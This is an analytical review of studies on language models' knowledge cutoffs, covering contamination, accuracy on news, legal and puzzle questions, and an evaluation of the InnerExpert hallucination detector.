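The divergence is 0 if the two models give every response the same probability. On the news questions, it was 8.47 for a 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO model, 12.27 for a distilled model of that size and 294.32 for s1.1-1.5B. Ordinary instruction tuning of the same base model gave 13.35. The method with the largest divergence also had the most refusals. But the GRPO and distilled groups refused less often than the instruction-tuned models, so a small divergence does not mean that refusals stay the same. Longer responses also tend to raise the divergence, since small differences at each token add up.

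The comparison between 2023 and 2025 is limited as a test of the cutoff because the models' accuracy on the 2023 questions was only 6.31%, which left almost no room for it to fall. One of the five instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but Pęzik and colleagues measured its cutoff as March 2023. Most of the 2023 questions may therefore have been about events after that model's actual cutoff.

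The averages also mix models of different sizes. The GRPO models have 1.5 or 4 billion parameters, while the instruction-tuned group includes models with 7, 8 and 14 billion. Some of the difference in refusals may come from size rather than reasoning training. All of the models are much smaller than today's leading systems, which may behave differently.

### Outdated answers and denied events

Until the end of 2024, a tenant in Germany who objected to a notice of termination had to do so in a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model that knows only the old rule will tell a tenant who emailed an objection in February 2025 that it is invalid.

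Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, built 115 questions of this kind from amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. A language model wrote the questions, and legal experts removed any for which the old and new law led to the same result. The researchers then gave the questions to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ends before that date, according to the paper. Another language model graded the answers.

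ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions and Claude on 24%, but neither received full marks for its legal reasoning on any of them. Prior and colleagues attribute the partial success to the fact that many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful. Random guessing would then be right half the time. Both models did worse than that, probably because they often applied the old law, which always leads to the wrong conclusion on these questions when applied correctly.

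The models rarely refused to answer. The prompt told them to answer only from supplied legal texts and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. This part of the experiment supplied no texts, so the prompt, taken literally, required a refusal every time, but ChatGPT-5.1 never refused and Claude refused 22 times.

When a program gave the models only the provisions in force on the date in the question, both reached the right conclusion at least 83% of the time. Web search helped less: ChatGPT-5.1 was right 47% of the time and Claude 63%. A model with access to current information can still get the answer wrong if the search returns the wrong version of the law or the model relies on its training data.

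A model can give an outdated answer even when the question does not mention a recent event. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action. The model cited older, less protective American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024. A researcher who identified post-cutoff questions only by their dates or news topics would have missed this one.

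Some answers deny a true event. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the date of the boxer George Foreman's death, responds that he "is still alive as of 2025". He died on 21 March 2025. The response would have been true a few months earlier, and they warn that a language model used as a grader may give it full marks. This error would label a false answer as correct in the data used to train or test a hallucination detector.

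### Why some answers are still right

Many events are scheduled long before they happen. Pęzik and colleagues listed scheduled events among their reasons for excluding questions, and they rejected a question about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral. Parliaments also often pass laws months before they take effect, which could be one reason why ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for applying the right version of the law on 14% of the German questions.

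News also tends to be repetitive. Dai and colleagues counted how often words appeared in headlines over the previous 100 days and found that the count closely predicted whether a word would appear the next day. A model that names a politician or company already prominent before its cutoff will therefore sometimes be right. Prices and annual figures also often change slowly. One Daily Oracle question is about the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone, and a model can rule out most of the options if its training data included the prices of earlier phones in the series.

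Short lists of options make guessing easier. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / m

At the end of Dai and colleagues' period, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options was 44.74%, which gives a k of about 26%. But a model that can rule out two implausible options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly without knowing anything about the event. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong options, which a language model wrote, may be less plausible than the right one. Their multiple-choice results for 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how many of the events the models knew about.

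The wording of a question can also give away the answer. Another Daily Oracle question asks whether the key witness in Donald Trump's New York trial in April 2024 will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". A model with no training data about the trial can infer from the question that Cohen was expected to be the key witness, and answer no. Open-ended questions can have the same problem. Kini and colleagues' example from November 2025 asks which illness could be more severe in the United States that year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, and influenza is an obvious guess in almost any November.

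### Telling the model today's date

A date in the prompt settles what "this year" means in a question like the one about the illness. It can also help a model identify that the event is later than its training data, so that it can refuse to answer or say that its information may be out of date. A model can do this reliably only if it has a reasonably accurate estimate of its own cutoff, and many models don't.

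When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021 as its cutoff. Most of Pęzik and colleagues' questions from 2021 to September 2023 are about events after that date, yet the model refused only 5.9% of the questions from before its measured cutoff. It refused 32.2% of the questions from after the measured cutoff. Its refusals therefore match its knowledge more closely than they match its stated cutoff, though still not very closely.

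Including dates in the questions did little to make the models in Prior and colleagues' experiment more cautious. The tenancy question gives the date the tenant received the notice, 10 February 2025, and every other question in the post-cutoff set also describes events after the amendment. A model can infer from a date that the case is recent, but not that the relevant law has changed. Without a search tool, it cannot check for amendments as a cautious lawyer would, and can only warn the user that there may have been some.

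It is less clear how much including the date in the prompt changes the refusal rate. Kasai and colleagues found that adding the date slightly lowered GPT-3's accuracy, but they compared correct answers, not refusals. Kini and colleagues gave the date in every prompt, so their results do not show how often the same models would have refused without it. Even with the date, the instruction-tuned models attempted about three quarters of the questions from late 2025.

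## What a fall in accuracy after the cutoff shows

Accuracy on news questions usually falls after a model's cutoff. The simplest explanation is that the later score is low because the model never read the answers and so lacks the facts. Researchers who test models on coding and mathematics often treat the same pattern as a sign of contamination, which means that the earlier score was too high because the test questions were in the training data and the model had memorised the answers.

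Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the training data. The later questions may be harder, or a change in topics or sources may have brought in more questions of a kind the model was never good at.

### Missing facts and missing skills

The plausible explanations for a fall in accuracy depend on what the questions require. A model cannot work out who won a prize awarded after its training data ends, so one that gets the winner wrong may still be good at answering questions about what it has read. But it may be able to solve a new programming problem, such as finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. If it solves such problems from before its cutoff but fails on equally hard later ones, it has probably memorised the earlier solutions without learning a general method.

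Memorisation and difficulty are hard to separate using accuracy alone. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share r of the earlier questions and can work out a share s of the rest. It remembers none of the later questions and can work out a share s′ of them. Then

earlier accuracy = r + (1 − r) · s

later accuracy = s′

fall = r · (1 − s) + (s − s′)

The first part of the fall comes from memorisation and the second from a change in difficulty. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, the model may have memorised 20% of the earlier questions, with the difficulty unchanged. It may also have memorised none, if the later questions were harder, or 40%, if they were easier (s = 33%, s′ = 50%). Accuracy may also stay the same despite memorisation. A model that memorised 20% of the earlier questions and could work out half of the rest would score 60% on them, and it could also score 60% on the later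 questions if they were slightly easier.

### Two kinds of question from the same papers

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined whether a fall in accuracy after the cutoff is a reliable sign of contamination. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions that each have one definite answer and take more than five steps of reasoning. After automatic filtering and a manual check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

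Zhang and colleagues then tested eight leading models of 2024 and 2025 without web search. The models came from four developers and included o4-mini itself. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed after its cutoff, in percentage points. The last column is for fill-in-the-blank questions, which they gave to only three of the models.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics, model-written | Mathematics, model-written | Fill-in-the-blank |
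|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 | – |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |

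On the model-written questions, accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 cases, and the average change over all 16 was a rise of 2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). Zhang and colleagues calculate this interval as if the 16 changes were independent. But all eight models answered the same questions, so a run of easy papers in 2025 would have raised all their scores. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

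They call the rise puzzling and suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones, which lead to easier questions. If so, the easier questions could have hidden a fall in accuracy, so the results can't rule out contamination. They acknowledge that contamination is possible even without a decline.

For the fill-in-the-blank questions, o4-mini removed five meaningful words or phrases from a paper's abstract, the models had to supply them, and another copy of o4-mini graded the answers. On 400 of the same papers, all three models did slightly worse after their cutoffs. Even if the roughly 2,000 blanks were independent, the standard error of each change would be about 2.2 points, so none of the three declines is clearly different from zero.

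The decline is larger on papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark whose model-written questions had also shown no decline. On fill-in-the-blank questions that Zhang and colleagues made from those papers, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 30.0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.1% to 42.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 45.1% to 41.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two measures of word overlap also fell for all three models.

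Zhang and colleagues think the rewriting explains the difference. A model that has read an abstract many times may remember the words blanked out of it, but a question that turns one of the paper's theorems into a long calculation looks nothing like the text it read. Filling a blank also depends largely on knowing a fact about the paper, while the calculation mostly requires mathematical skill, which doesn't go out of date. The results would therefore probably differ even if the models had memorised none of the questions.

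Some blanks don't require memory either. One abstract begins by defining "the [blank] Schur process" and later refers to "symplectic Schur processes", so a model can fill the blank by reading the rest of the abstract. Such blanks would make any real decline in accuracy look smaller.

### What happens when the questions are reworded

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond research papers using LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known release dates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems released after their cutoffs. The researchers used o4-mini to rewrite 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024 so that the same method would still solve them. In one, an "array" of numbers became a "list of integer weights", and in another, square brackets replaced round ones. Neither model showed a clear decline after its cutoff on the rewritten problems.

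This result is better evidence of memorisation than the comparison of papers, because the rewritten problems require the same skill as the originals. If the model had memorised the originals, rewriting them should lower its accuracy on the earlier problems but barely change it on the later ones. But the gap can also shrink if the rewriting introduces mistakes. For example, if a tenth of the problems in each period became unsolvable, accuracy would fall by a tenth in both periods, and so would the gap.

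They also wrote multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia's archive of current events, in the style of FreshQA. o4-mini reworded the questions but left the options unchanged. Here the decline shrank, but it disappeared for only one of the three models:

| Model | Change after cutoff, original | Change after cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
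| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

The remaining decline for GPT-4o-mini is unsurprising. Rewording a question can stop a model from matching it to a sentence in its training data, but the model still lacks facts about events missing from that data. Zhang and colleagues report only the changes in accuracy, not the accuracies themselves, so it is unclear whether the rewording made the earlier questions harder or the later ones easier.

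They also looked for traces of the source papers inside a model. They used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public, and 40 papers known to be in that data. An influence function estimates how much a training document z contributed to an answer:

I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's error on the document. G describes the curvature of the error, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high if adjusting the parameters to fit the document better would also make the answer more probable.

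Zhang and colleagues ranked 10,000 training documents in this way, including the 40 papers. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper came first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For model-written questions, it came first 17.5% of the time and was in the top three 25% of the time.

This fits their explanation, but a fill-in-the-blank question copies part of the paper almost exactly. Nearly identical texts tend to have similar gradients (the ∇ terms in the formula), so the paper might rank highly even if the model could not recall the missing words. Running the same calculation on papers outside the training data would help show how much of the effect comes from the shared wording.

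### New clues about old facts

In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that they compressed to 9 gigabytes, on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, dating from 1984 to 2025. It answered 67.0% correctly, judged by exact or close matches to the official response. On the 8,950 clues that aired from 2025 onwards, after the model's cutoff, it answered 65.0% correctly. The 67.0% figure appears to include these later clues, but they are too few to affect the comparison.

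The two-point difference is about four times the standard error for 8,950 clues, so it is probably not due to chance in which clues were chosen. But it is small compared with the ordinary variation between years. The model's accuracy has ranged from about 65% to 70% on clues broadcast since the late 1990s.

Noever and McKee conclude that the model's knowledge is transferable and does not depend on having seen particular clues. The first part of the test supports this, because Qwen did nearly as well on clues written after its training, which it could not have memorised. If the older and newer clues are equally hard, the formula above implies that, with a fall from 67% to 65%, Qwen answered only about 6% of the older clues from memory of the clue itself.

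But they also describe the result as the ability to generalise beyond what the model absorbed in training, and most new clues probably don't test that. Three new clues listed by The Jeopardy! Fan (2025), a fan site, are about old facts, as is RealtimeQA's question about Internet Explorer. The answer to the final clue on 21 July 2025 was a place named in a 17th-century English translation of the *Aeneid*, a clue from 1 July was about an actor interred in Westminster Abbey in 1991, and the answer to the final clue on 23 January was the Ural River.

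Three clues are too few to show how common this is, but Noever and McKee describe the show as a test of knowledge ranging from ancient history to geography. Most of the clues are therefore not about events after the cutoff.

Qwen could even have missed every clue about new events and still shown only this small fall. Suppose 3% of the later clues were about such events, and Qwen got them all wrong but still answered 67% of the others correctly. Its accuracy would be 0.97 × 67%, or about 65%, which is what Noever and McKee found. They would have to score the clues about events in 2025 separately to find out whether this happened.

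They also gave Claude Opus 4.8 two samples of 300 clues, and it correctly answered 96% of the sample from the full collection and 95% of the later one. With samples this small, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The later sample isn't a post-cutoff test for this model either, because the clues end in 2025 and Opus 4.8's training data runs until January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

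The same problem affects *ORQA*, a set of 480 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) took the questions from the websites of regulators and professional bodies, and compared each model's accuracy on sources published before and after its cutoff. They found that 14 of the 15 models did at least as well on the later sources, and take this as evidence against memorisation. But a safety limit in a document from 2025 may be decades old.

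The dates are also uncertain. Krishnan and colleagues could date only 219 of the questions, 133 of them by assuming a date for the whole website. They used January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic says its training data runs until August 2025. GPT-5.4 had only three questions from after its cutoff. It answered each one three times and got seven of the nine answers right, a score of 77.8%.

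### Fifty-six recent puzzles

Riddles and logic puzzles depend much less on recent facts, so a fall in accuracy on new ones would be better evidence that a model had memorised the old ones. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists write puzzles for each other and mark the correct answer. For example, the answer to a riddle about "the beginning of eternity" and "the end of time and space" is the letter E, and knowing about recent events would not help a model find it.

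They tested nine models on 255 puzzles that did not need images. Of these, 163 dated from 2020 or earlier and 56 from May or June 2026, after the stated cutoffs of six of the models. The other three have a stated cutoff of June 2026, so their training data may include the latest puzzles. The table leaves out the 36 puzzles from the years in between.

| Model | Stated cutoff before May 2026? | Accuracy, 2020 or earlier | Accuracy, May–June 2026 | Fall (points) |
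|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | yes | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | no | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |

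All nine models did worse on the latest puzzles. If memorisation were the only cause, the three models whose training data could have included those puzzles should have fallen less than the other six. They fell more, by an average of 15.4 points compared with 10.6. The comparison isn't decisive, because the training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff may include very little from May and June.

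The individual falls are also very uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 of the 163 older puzzles and 30 of the 56 latest ones, a difference of 7.8 points before rounding. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.613 · 0.387 / 163 + 0.536 · 0.464 / 56) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 7.8 ± 1.96 · 7.7, which runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 23. With equal numbers of old and new puzzles, it would take about 310 of each for a fall of this size to be distinguishable from zero.

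Sharma and colleagues report that only the three largest falls exceed twice their standard error. Two of these are for Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, whose cutoffs are too late for the test. The nine falls are also not independent evidence, because the models tend to fail on the same puzzles. Opus 5.5 fails 28% of the time overall, but 73% of the time on puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol fails. A few unusually hard puzzles among the 56 could therefore have lowered every model's score.

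Some evidence suggests that the newer puzzles are harder. In a larger run with a slightly different scoring method, Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier but 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. Its cutoff cannot explain that fall, although the older puzzles may also have had more time to be copied around the web.

The puzzles have changed in at least one measurable way. About 20% of the full collection comes with hints from the author, compared with 15% of the puzzles posted after April 2026. Removing the hints from puzzles that had them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Opus 5.5. A fall of five or six percentage points in the share of puzzles with hints would therefore lower these models' overall accuracy by less than one point, far too little to explain the falls in the table.

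A separate check on puzzles with images also found no clear sign of memorisation. Sharma and colleagues withheld the images so that a model would do better if it had memorised the puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of those posted after its cutoff. The later group had only 20 puzzles, so this is weak evidence too. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of exposure in training from that of a change in difficulty, and they present their results by date as a diagnostic rather than a measurement of contamination.

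### What each result supports

The same change in accuracy supports different conclusions depending on what the questions ask for.

| Questions | If accuracy falls | If accuracy does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| News about new events | The model probably lacks the facts, especially if models with different cutoffs fall at different times. | The answers may be easy to guess, or the model's real cutoff may be later than assumed. |
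| New questions about old facts | The model may have memorised earlier questions, or some of the new ones may depend on recent events. | The model can use facts it has read when the wording is new. |
| Problems that need only reasoning | The model may have memorised earlier problems, or the later ones may be harder. | The skill probably carries over to new problems, unless easier problems are hiding a fall. |

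A fall in accuracy on news questions is therefore poor evidence that a model generalises badly. Steady scores on new quiz clues are also poor evidence that it can answer questions about recent events. In all three cases, a change in the difficulty of the questions can cause a fall or hide one.

A hallucination detector can recognise the signs of a guess about who won a prize without having data on the winner. Its task is closer to solving a new problem than to recalling recent events. But in a temporal test, the host model it judges may lack the facts, so the host's answers can change even if the detector's skill stays the same.

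## A hallucination detector trained on 2024–2025 questions and tested on 2026 questions

Fonseca and colleagues trained their detector, InnerExpert, on RealtimeQA questions from 2024 and 2025, and it ranked the answers to questions from January to June 2026 well. But the host models generated half of the answers with a passage of evidence in the prompt and half without one, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

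InnerExpert works only with mixture-of-experts models, because some of its signals come from parts that other models lack. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses eight per token. The other model, a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, has 30 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per token, plus one that is always active.

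### From signals to a score

In each layer, a component called the router chooses the experts. It takes the layer's current representation of the token, h, and computes a probability for each expert:

g = softmax(W · h)

Here W is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer runs the experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

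Router entropy measures how undecided the router is:

router entropy = −Σ gᵢ log gᵢ

If four experts have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If all four have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. Fonseca and colleagues expect high entropy when the model knows too little about the input. They base this partly on research with vision models, where disagreement between experts was a sign of missing knowledge.

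Expert usage tracks which experts the host has relied on so far in the answer. For each token t, a list cₜ holds the router's probability for every expert it selected and 0 for the rest. The usage after t tokens is the sum of these lists, rescaled to add up to 1:

uₜ = (c₁ + … + cₜ) / (total of all their entries)

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two per token. The lists for the first two tokens are (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0). Their sum is (1.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0), and dividing by the total of 1.8 gives usage shares u of 0.61, 0.17, 0.22 and 0. Two further signals summarise how spread out the shares are. The Gini impurity, 1 − Σ u², is 0.55 here, and the effective number of experts, 1 / Σ u², is 2.2.

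The remaining signals measure how similar the selected experts' outputs are and summarise the hidden states and attention weights. Together they give 1,360 numbers per token on OLMoE and 4,470 on Gemma, most of which are usage shares.

A classifier turns the numbers for each token into a score s between 0 and 1. Fonseca and colleagues tried five kinds: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost, a small neural network (MLP) and a transformer. The score for the whole answer is the highest score of any of its tokens:

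S = max(s₁, …, s_T)

One token above the threshold is therefore enough to flag an answer, which makes sense if a single wrong name makes the answer false. But it also makes the detector more likely to wrongly flag long answers. If every token in a correct answer had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the detector would wrongly flag 6% of three-token answers and 55% of forty-token answers.

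### Two answers to every question

Each host answered all 2,318 training questions and all 365 test questions twice, once with only the question and once with a passage of evidence, for a total of 4,636 training answers and 730 test answers per host. The prompt asked for "very concise answers to questions about recent events" and gave the question's date, which is itself a possible shortcut.

GLM-5.1, a large open model, then judged the answers. It compared each answer with the passage, even when the host had answered without it, and returned a label and a list of hallucinated phrases. Any token that overlapped one of these phrases counted as hallucinated.

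Some questions had no passage. One from May 2024 asked for the name of a new restaurant in Rehoboth Beach, Delaware. In the version that should have included evidence, Gemma asked for the missing text and said it could not identify the restaurant. The judge marked both this refusal and Gemma's refusal in the version without evidence as correct.

Fonseca and colleagues chose each classifier's settings by comparing F1 scores on a held-out 10% of the training data. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split, so the classifier could not train on one and be scored on the other. They then refitted each classifier on all the data from 2024 and 2025 and chose the threshold with the best F1 on that same data.

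### Scores on the 2026 questions

The main trained baseline was HaluNet (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a detector designed for ordinary language models. It combines the probability of each token the host wrote, the entropy of the host's probabilities for the next token, and the hidden states from one middle layer. A small network processes each of these, and a final step weights the three results to produce one score for the whole answer rather than a score for each token.

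The table gives AUROC on the 2026 questions, measured against the judge's labels. The last three methods are not trained on labelled answers. Semantic Energy and SelfCheckGPT compare several sampled answers to the same question.

| Detector | Gemma, answers | Gemma, tokens | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert, XGBoost | 0.938 | 0.805 | 0.928 | 0.810 |
| InnerExpert, MLP | 0.939 | 0.756 | 0.953 | 0.840 |
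| InnerExpert, logistic regression | 0.927 | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| InnerExpert, transformer | 0.902 | 0.716 | 0.649 | 0.718 |
| InnerExpert, random forest | 0.870 | 0.749 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| HaluNet | 0.937 | – | 0.953 | – |
| Semantic Energy | 0.553 | – | 0.910 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.713 | – | 0.812 | – |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.701 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.653 |

HaluNet matches the best version of InnerExpert on both hosts without using signals from the router or the experts. It is also faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per 100 tokens on OLMoE compared with 3.5 for InnerExpert. The expert signals therefore don't seem necessary for a good score on the 2026 questions, although they let InnerExpert mark individual tokens. Fonseca and colleagues wrote their own version of HaluNet because no public code existed. They used a larger network and a higher learning rate than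 Tong and colleagues, so the original might score differently.

Semantic Energy scored 0.910 on OLMoE's answers without learning anything from the 2024–2025 questions. A high score on OLMoE's answers is therefore weak evidence that a detector is using something it learned from earlier news.

All the InnerExpert versions score lower on tokens than the best versions do on answers. On Gemma, the XGBoost version scores 0.938 on answers and 0.805 on tokens. It is better at recognising that an answer contains a hallucination than at finding where the hallucination is.

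The individual signals also behave differently on the two hosts. Router entropy alone has an average answer-level AUROC of 0.565 on OLMoE and 0.327 on Gemma across the five test datasets. Hallucinated answers on Gemma thus tended to have lower router entropy than correct ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A trained classifier can learn either direction from labelled answers, but the direction it learns on one host may be wrong for another.

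### The case for testing on later events

Fonseca and colleagues note that a host repeating a mistake from its training data or from the supplied passage may show no sign of uncertainty, and a detector that looks for uncertainty will then miss the error. They use questions about events after training because, they argue, most wrong answers to these questions are fabrications, as the host has nothing to repeat.

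The argument is strongest when a question is about a new event and the host answers without evidence. Otherwise, the host can repeat an outdated answer or a mistake in a passage. The argument also applies to training questions about events the host never read about, so it does not by itself distinguish the test from the training data.

They also say that InnerExpert's token-level AUROC is higher on the 2026 questions than on the four other datasets, and suggest that InnerExpert has therefore not overfitted to the training period. The AUROC is highest on the 2026 questions for four of the ten combinations of host and classifier. For the best classifier on Gemma, it is only 0.003 higher than on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

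Comparing scores with those on other datasets also cannot show whether time made a difference. Even if the detector would have scored 0.97 on unseen questions from 2025 and fell to 0.94 on those from 2026, it could still do better on news than on questions about Wikipedia because it trained on news.

Fonseca and colleagues do not report a score on unseen questions from 2024 and 2025. They mention a held-out test set, but the only RealtimeQA scores they report are for 2026. They used about 230 validation questions to choose settings and did not publish the scores. The results therefore show how well the detector worked on 2026 questions, but not whether it did better or worse than on questions from the earlier years.

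### What the hosts could have known

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4's pre-training data ends in January 2025, in the middle of the detector's training period. If the training questions were spread evenly over that period, about half of them were about news from after the cutoff, like the 2026 questions.

Gemma also seems to have known little about the earlier half of the training questions. Without evidence, it answered 338 of the 2,318 correctly. Even if all 338 were about events before the cutoff, it would have answered only about 29% of that half correctly.

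The date in the prompt may have contributed to this. One question, dated 5 January 2024, was who had beaten the 16-year-old Luke Littler to become darts world champion. Gemma replied that the tournament was still going on, although its training data extends a year past that date. It may have inferred from the date that the final had not yet taken place.

Some of the 338 correct answers may also be refusals, like the ones about the restaurant in Delaware. Google DeepMind reports using training examples that encourage hedging and refusals to reduce hallucinations. A detector could score well on these answers by recognising refusals, which is easier than telling a true name from a false one.

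The OLMoE host has no stated cutoff. Its documentation page, *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924-Instruct* (2024), gives only a release date of September 2024. The model's developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its models' training data. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes this data as a mixture of DCLM-Baseline and parts of Dolma 1.7, two existing collections. More than 95% of the text comes from the web, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers a later model trained on the same data.

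OLMoE was released before the last 15 months of the period covered by the training questions, so it cannot have trained on anything about those months or the 2026 news. Its data probably ends well before its release, since the developers had to process the text and train the model first. If the data ends before 2024, it contains none of the new events from either period. When given no evidence, OLMoE gave just six correct answers to the training questions, which is consistent with this, but a small model might also do badly on news that its training data did cover.

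The share of hallucinated answers rose on both hosts in 2026, from 49.4% to 54.4% on Gemma and from 83.0% to 87.0% on OLMoE. The host's lack of knowledge can't explain the rise on OLMoE, because almost all of its answers without evidence were already hallucinated. In 2026, 635 of OLMoE's 730 answers were hallucinated. Even if that included all 365 answers written without evidence, 270 of the 365 written with evidence must have been hallucinated too. That is at least 74.0%, compared with 66.2% in 2024 and 2025. The later passages may have been less helpful or missing more often, or the questions may have been harder to answer from a passage.

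### Sorting answers by whether the host had evidence

The labels in the training set depend heavily on the evidence condition, that is, on whether the host had a passage.

| Host and condition | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, without evidence | 1,980 | 338 |
| Gemma, with evidence | 309 | 2,009 |
| OLMoE, without evidence | 2,312 | 6 |
| OLMoE, with evidence | 1,535 | 783 |

Consider a rule that ignores the answer and gives a score of 1 if the host had no evidence and 0 if it did. Let a be the share of hallucinated answers that lacked evidence and b the share of correct answers that lacked it. For a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the rule is right if only the hallucinated one lacked evidence and wrong if only the correct one did. The other pairs are ties, which count half, so

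AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

On Gemma, a is 1,980 / 2,289, or 0.865, and b is 338 / 2,347, or 0.144. The rule's AUROC on the training period is therefore (1 + 0.865 − 0.144) / 2 = 0.86. On OLMoE, it is 0.80. Fonseca and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated here from the published counts.

InnerExpert receives no label for whether the host had a passage, but a classifier could estimate this from the answer's length or the host's hidden states. In the published examples, Gemma's answers with evidence are often very short, such as "19%" or "Queen Mary 2", while most of its answers without evidence are full sentences. Some of InnerExpert's signals change with length. Its attention score, for example, adds a term for each token, so it partly reflects how many tokens the host has written. The passage also affects the host's hidden states directly.

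Fonseca and colleagues describe the contrast between the two conditions as helpful because it gives the classifier enough examples of both labels. In practice, answers written without evidence are more likely to be false, but whoever runs the system doesn't need a detector to know whether it supplied a passage. A detector is useful if it can pick out the false answers among those written under the same condition.

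Fonseca and colleagues do not break down the 2026 labels by condition, but the totals allow some estimates. Of Gemma's 730 answers, 397 were hallucinated and 333 were correct. The table shows two possible breakdowns, one with the hallucination rate with evidence held at its earlier level and the other with the rate without evidence held at its earlier level. The last column gives the lowest average within-condition AUROC that could produce the reported 0.938, assuming the detector ranked every pair of answers from different conditions correctly.

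| Assumption about Gemma in 2026 | Hallucinated without evidence | Hallucinated with evidence | AUROC of the evidence rule | Lowest average AUROC within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with evidence unchanged | 348 of 365 | 49 of 365 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Rate without evidence unchanged | 312 of 365 | 85 of 365 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Under either assumption, then, InnerExpert must have some ability beyond recognising the evidence condition. But under the first assumption that ability could be fairly weak, since a score of 0.62 within conditions would be much less impressive than 0.938.

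The same calculation is more favourable to the detector on OLMoE. If all 365 answers without evidence were hallucinated, the evidence rule would have an AUROC of 0.79. InnerExpert with XGBoost would then need an AUROC of at least 0.83 among the answers with evidence to reach its overall 0.928. That would show real skill at recognising when the host had misread or gone beyond a passage. But we would learn almost nothing about how well the detector spots false answers given from memory, because there would be no correct answers from memory to compare them with.

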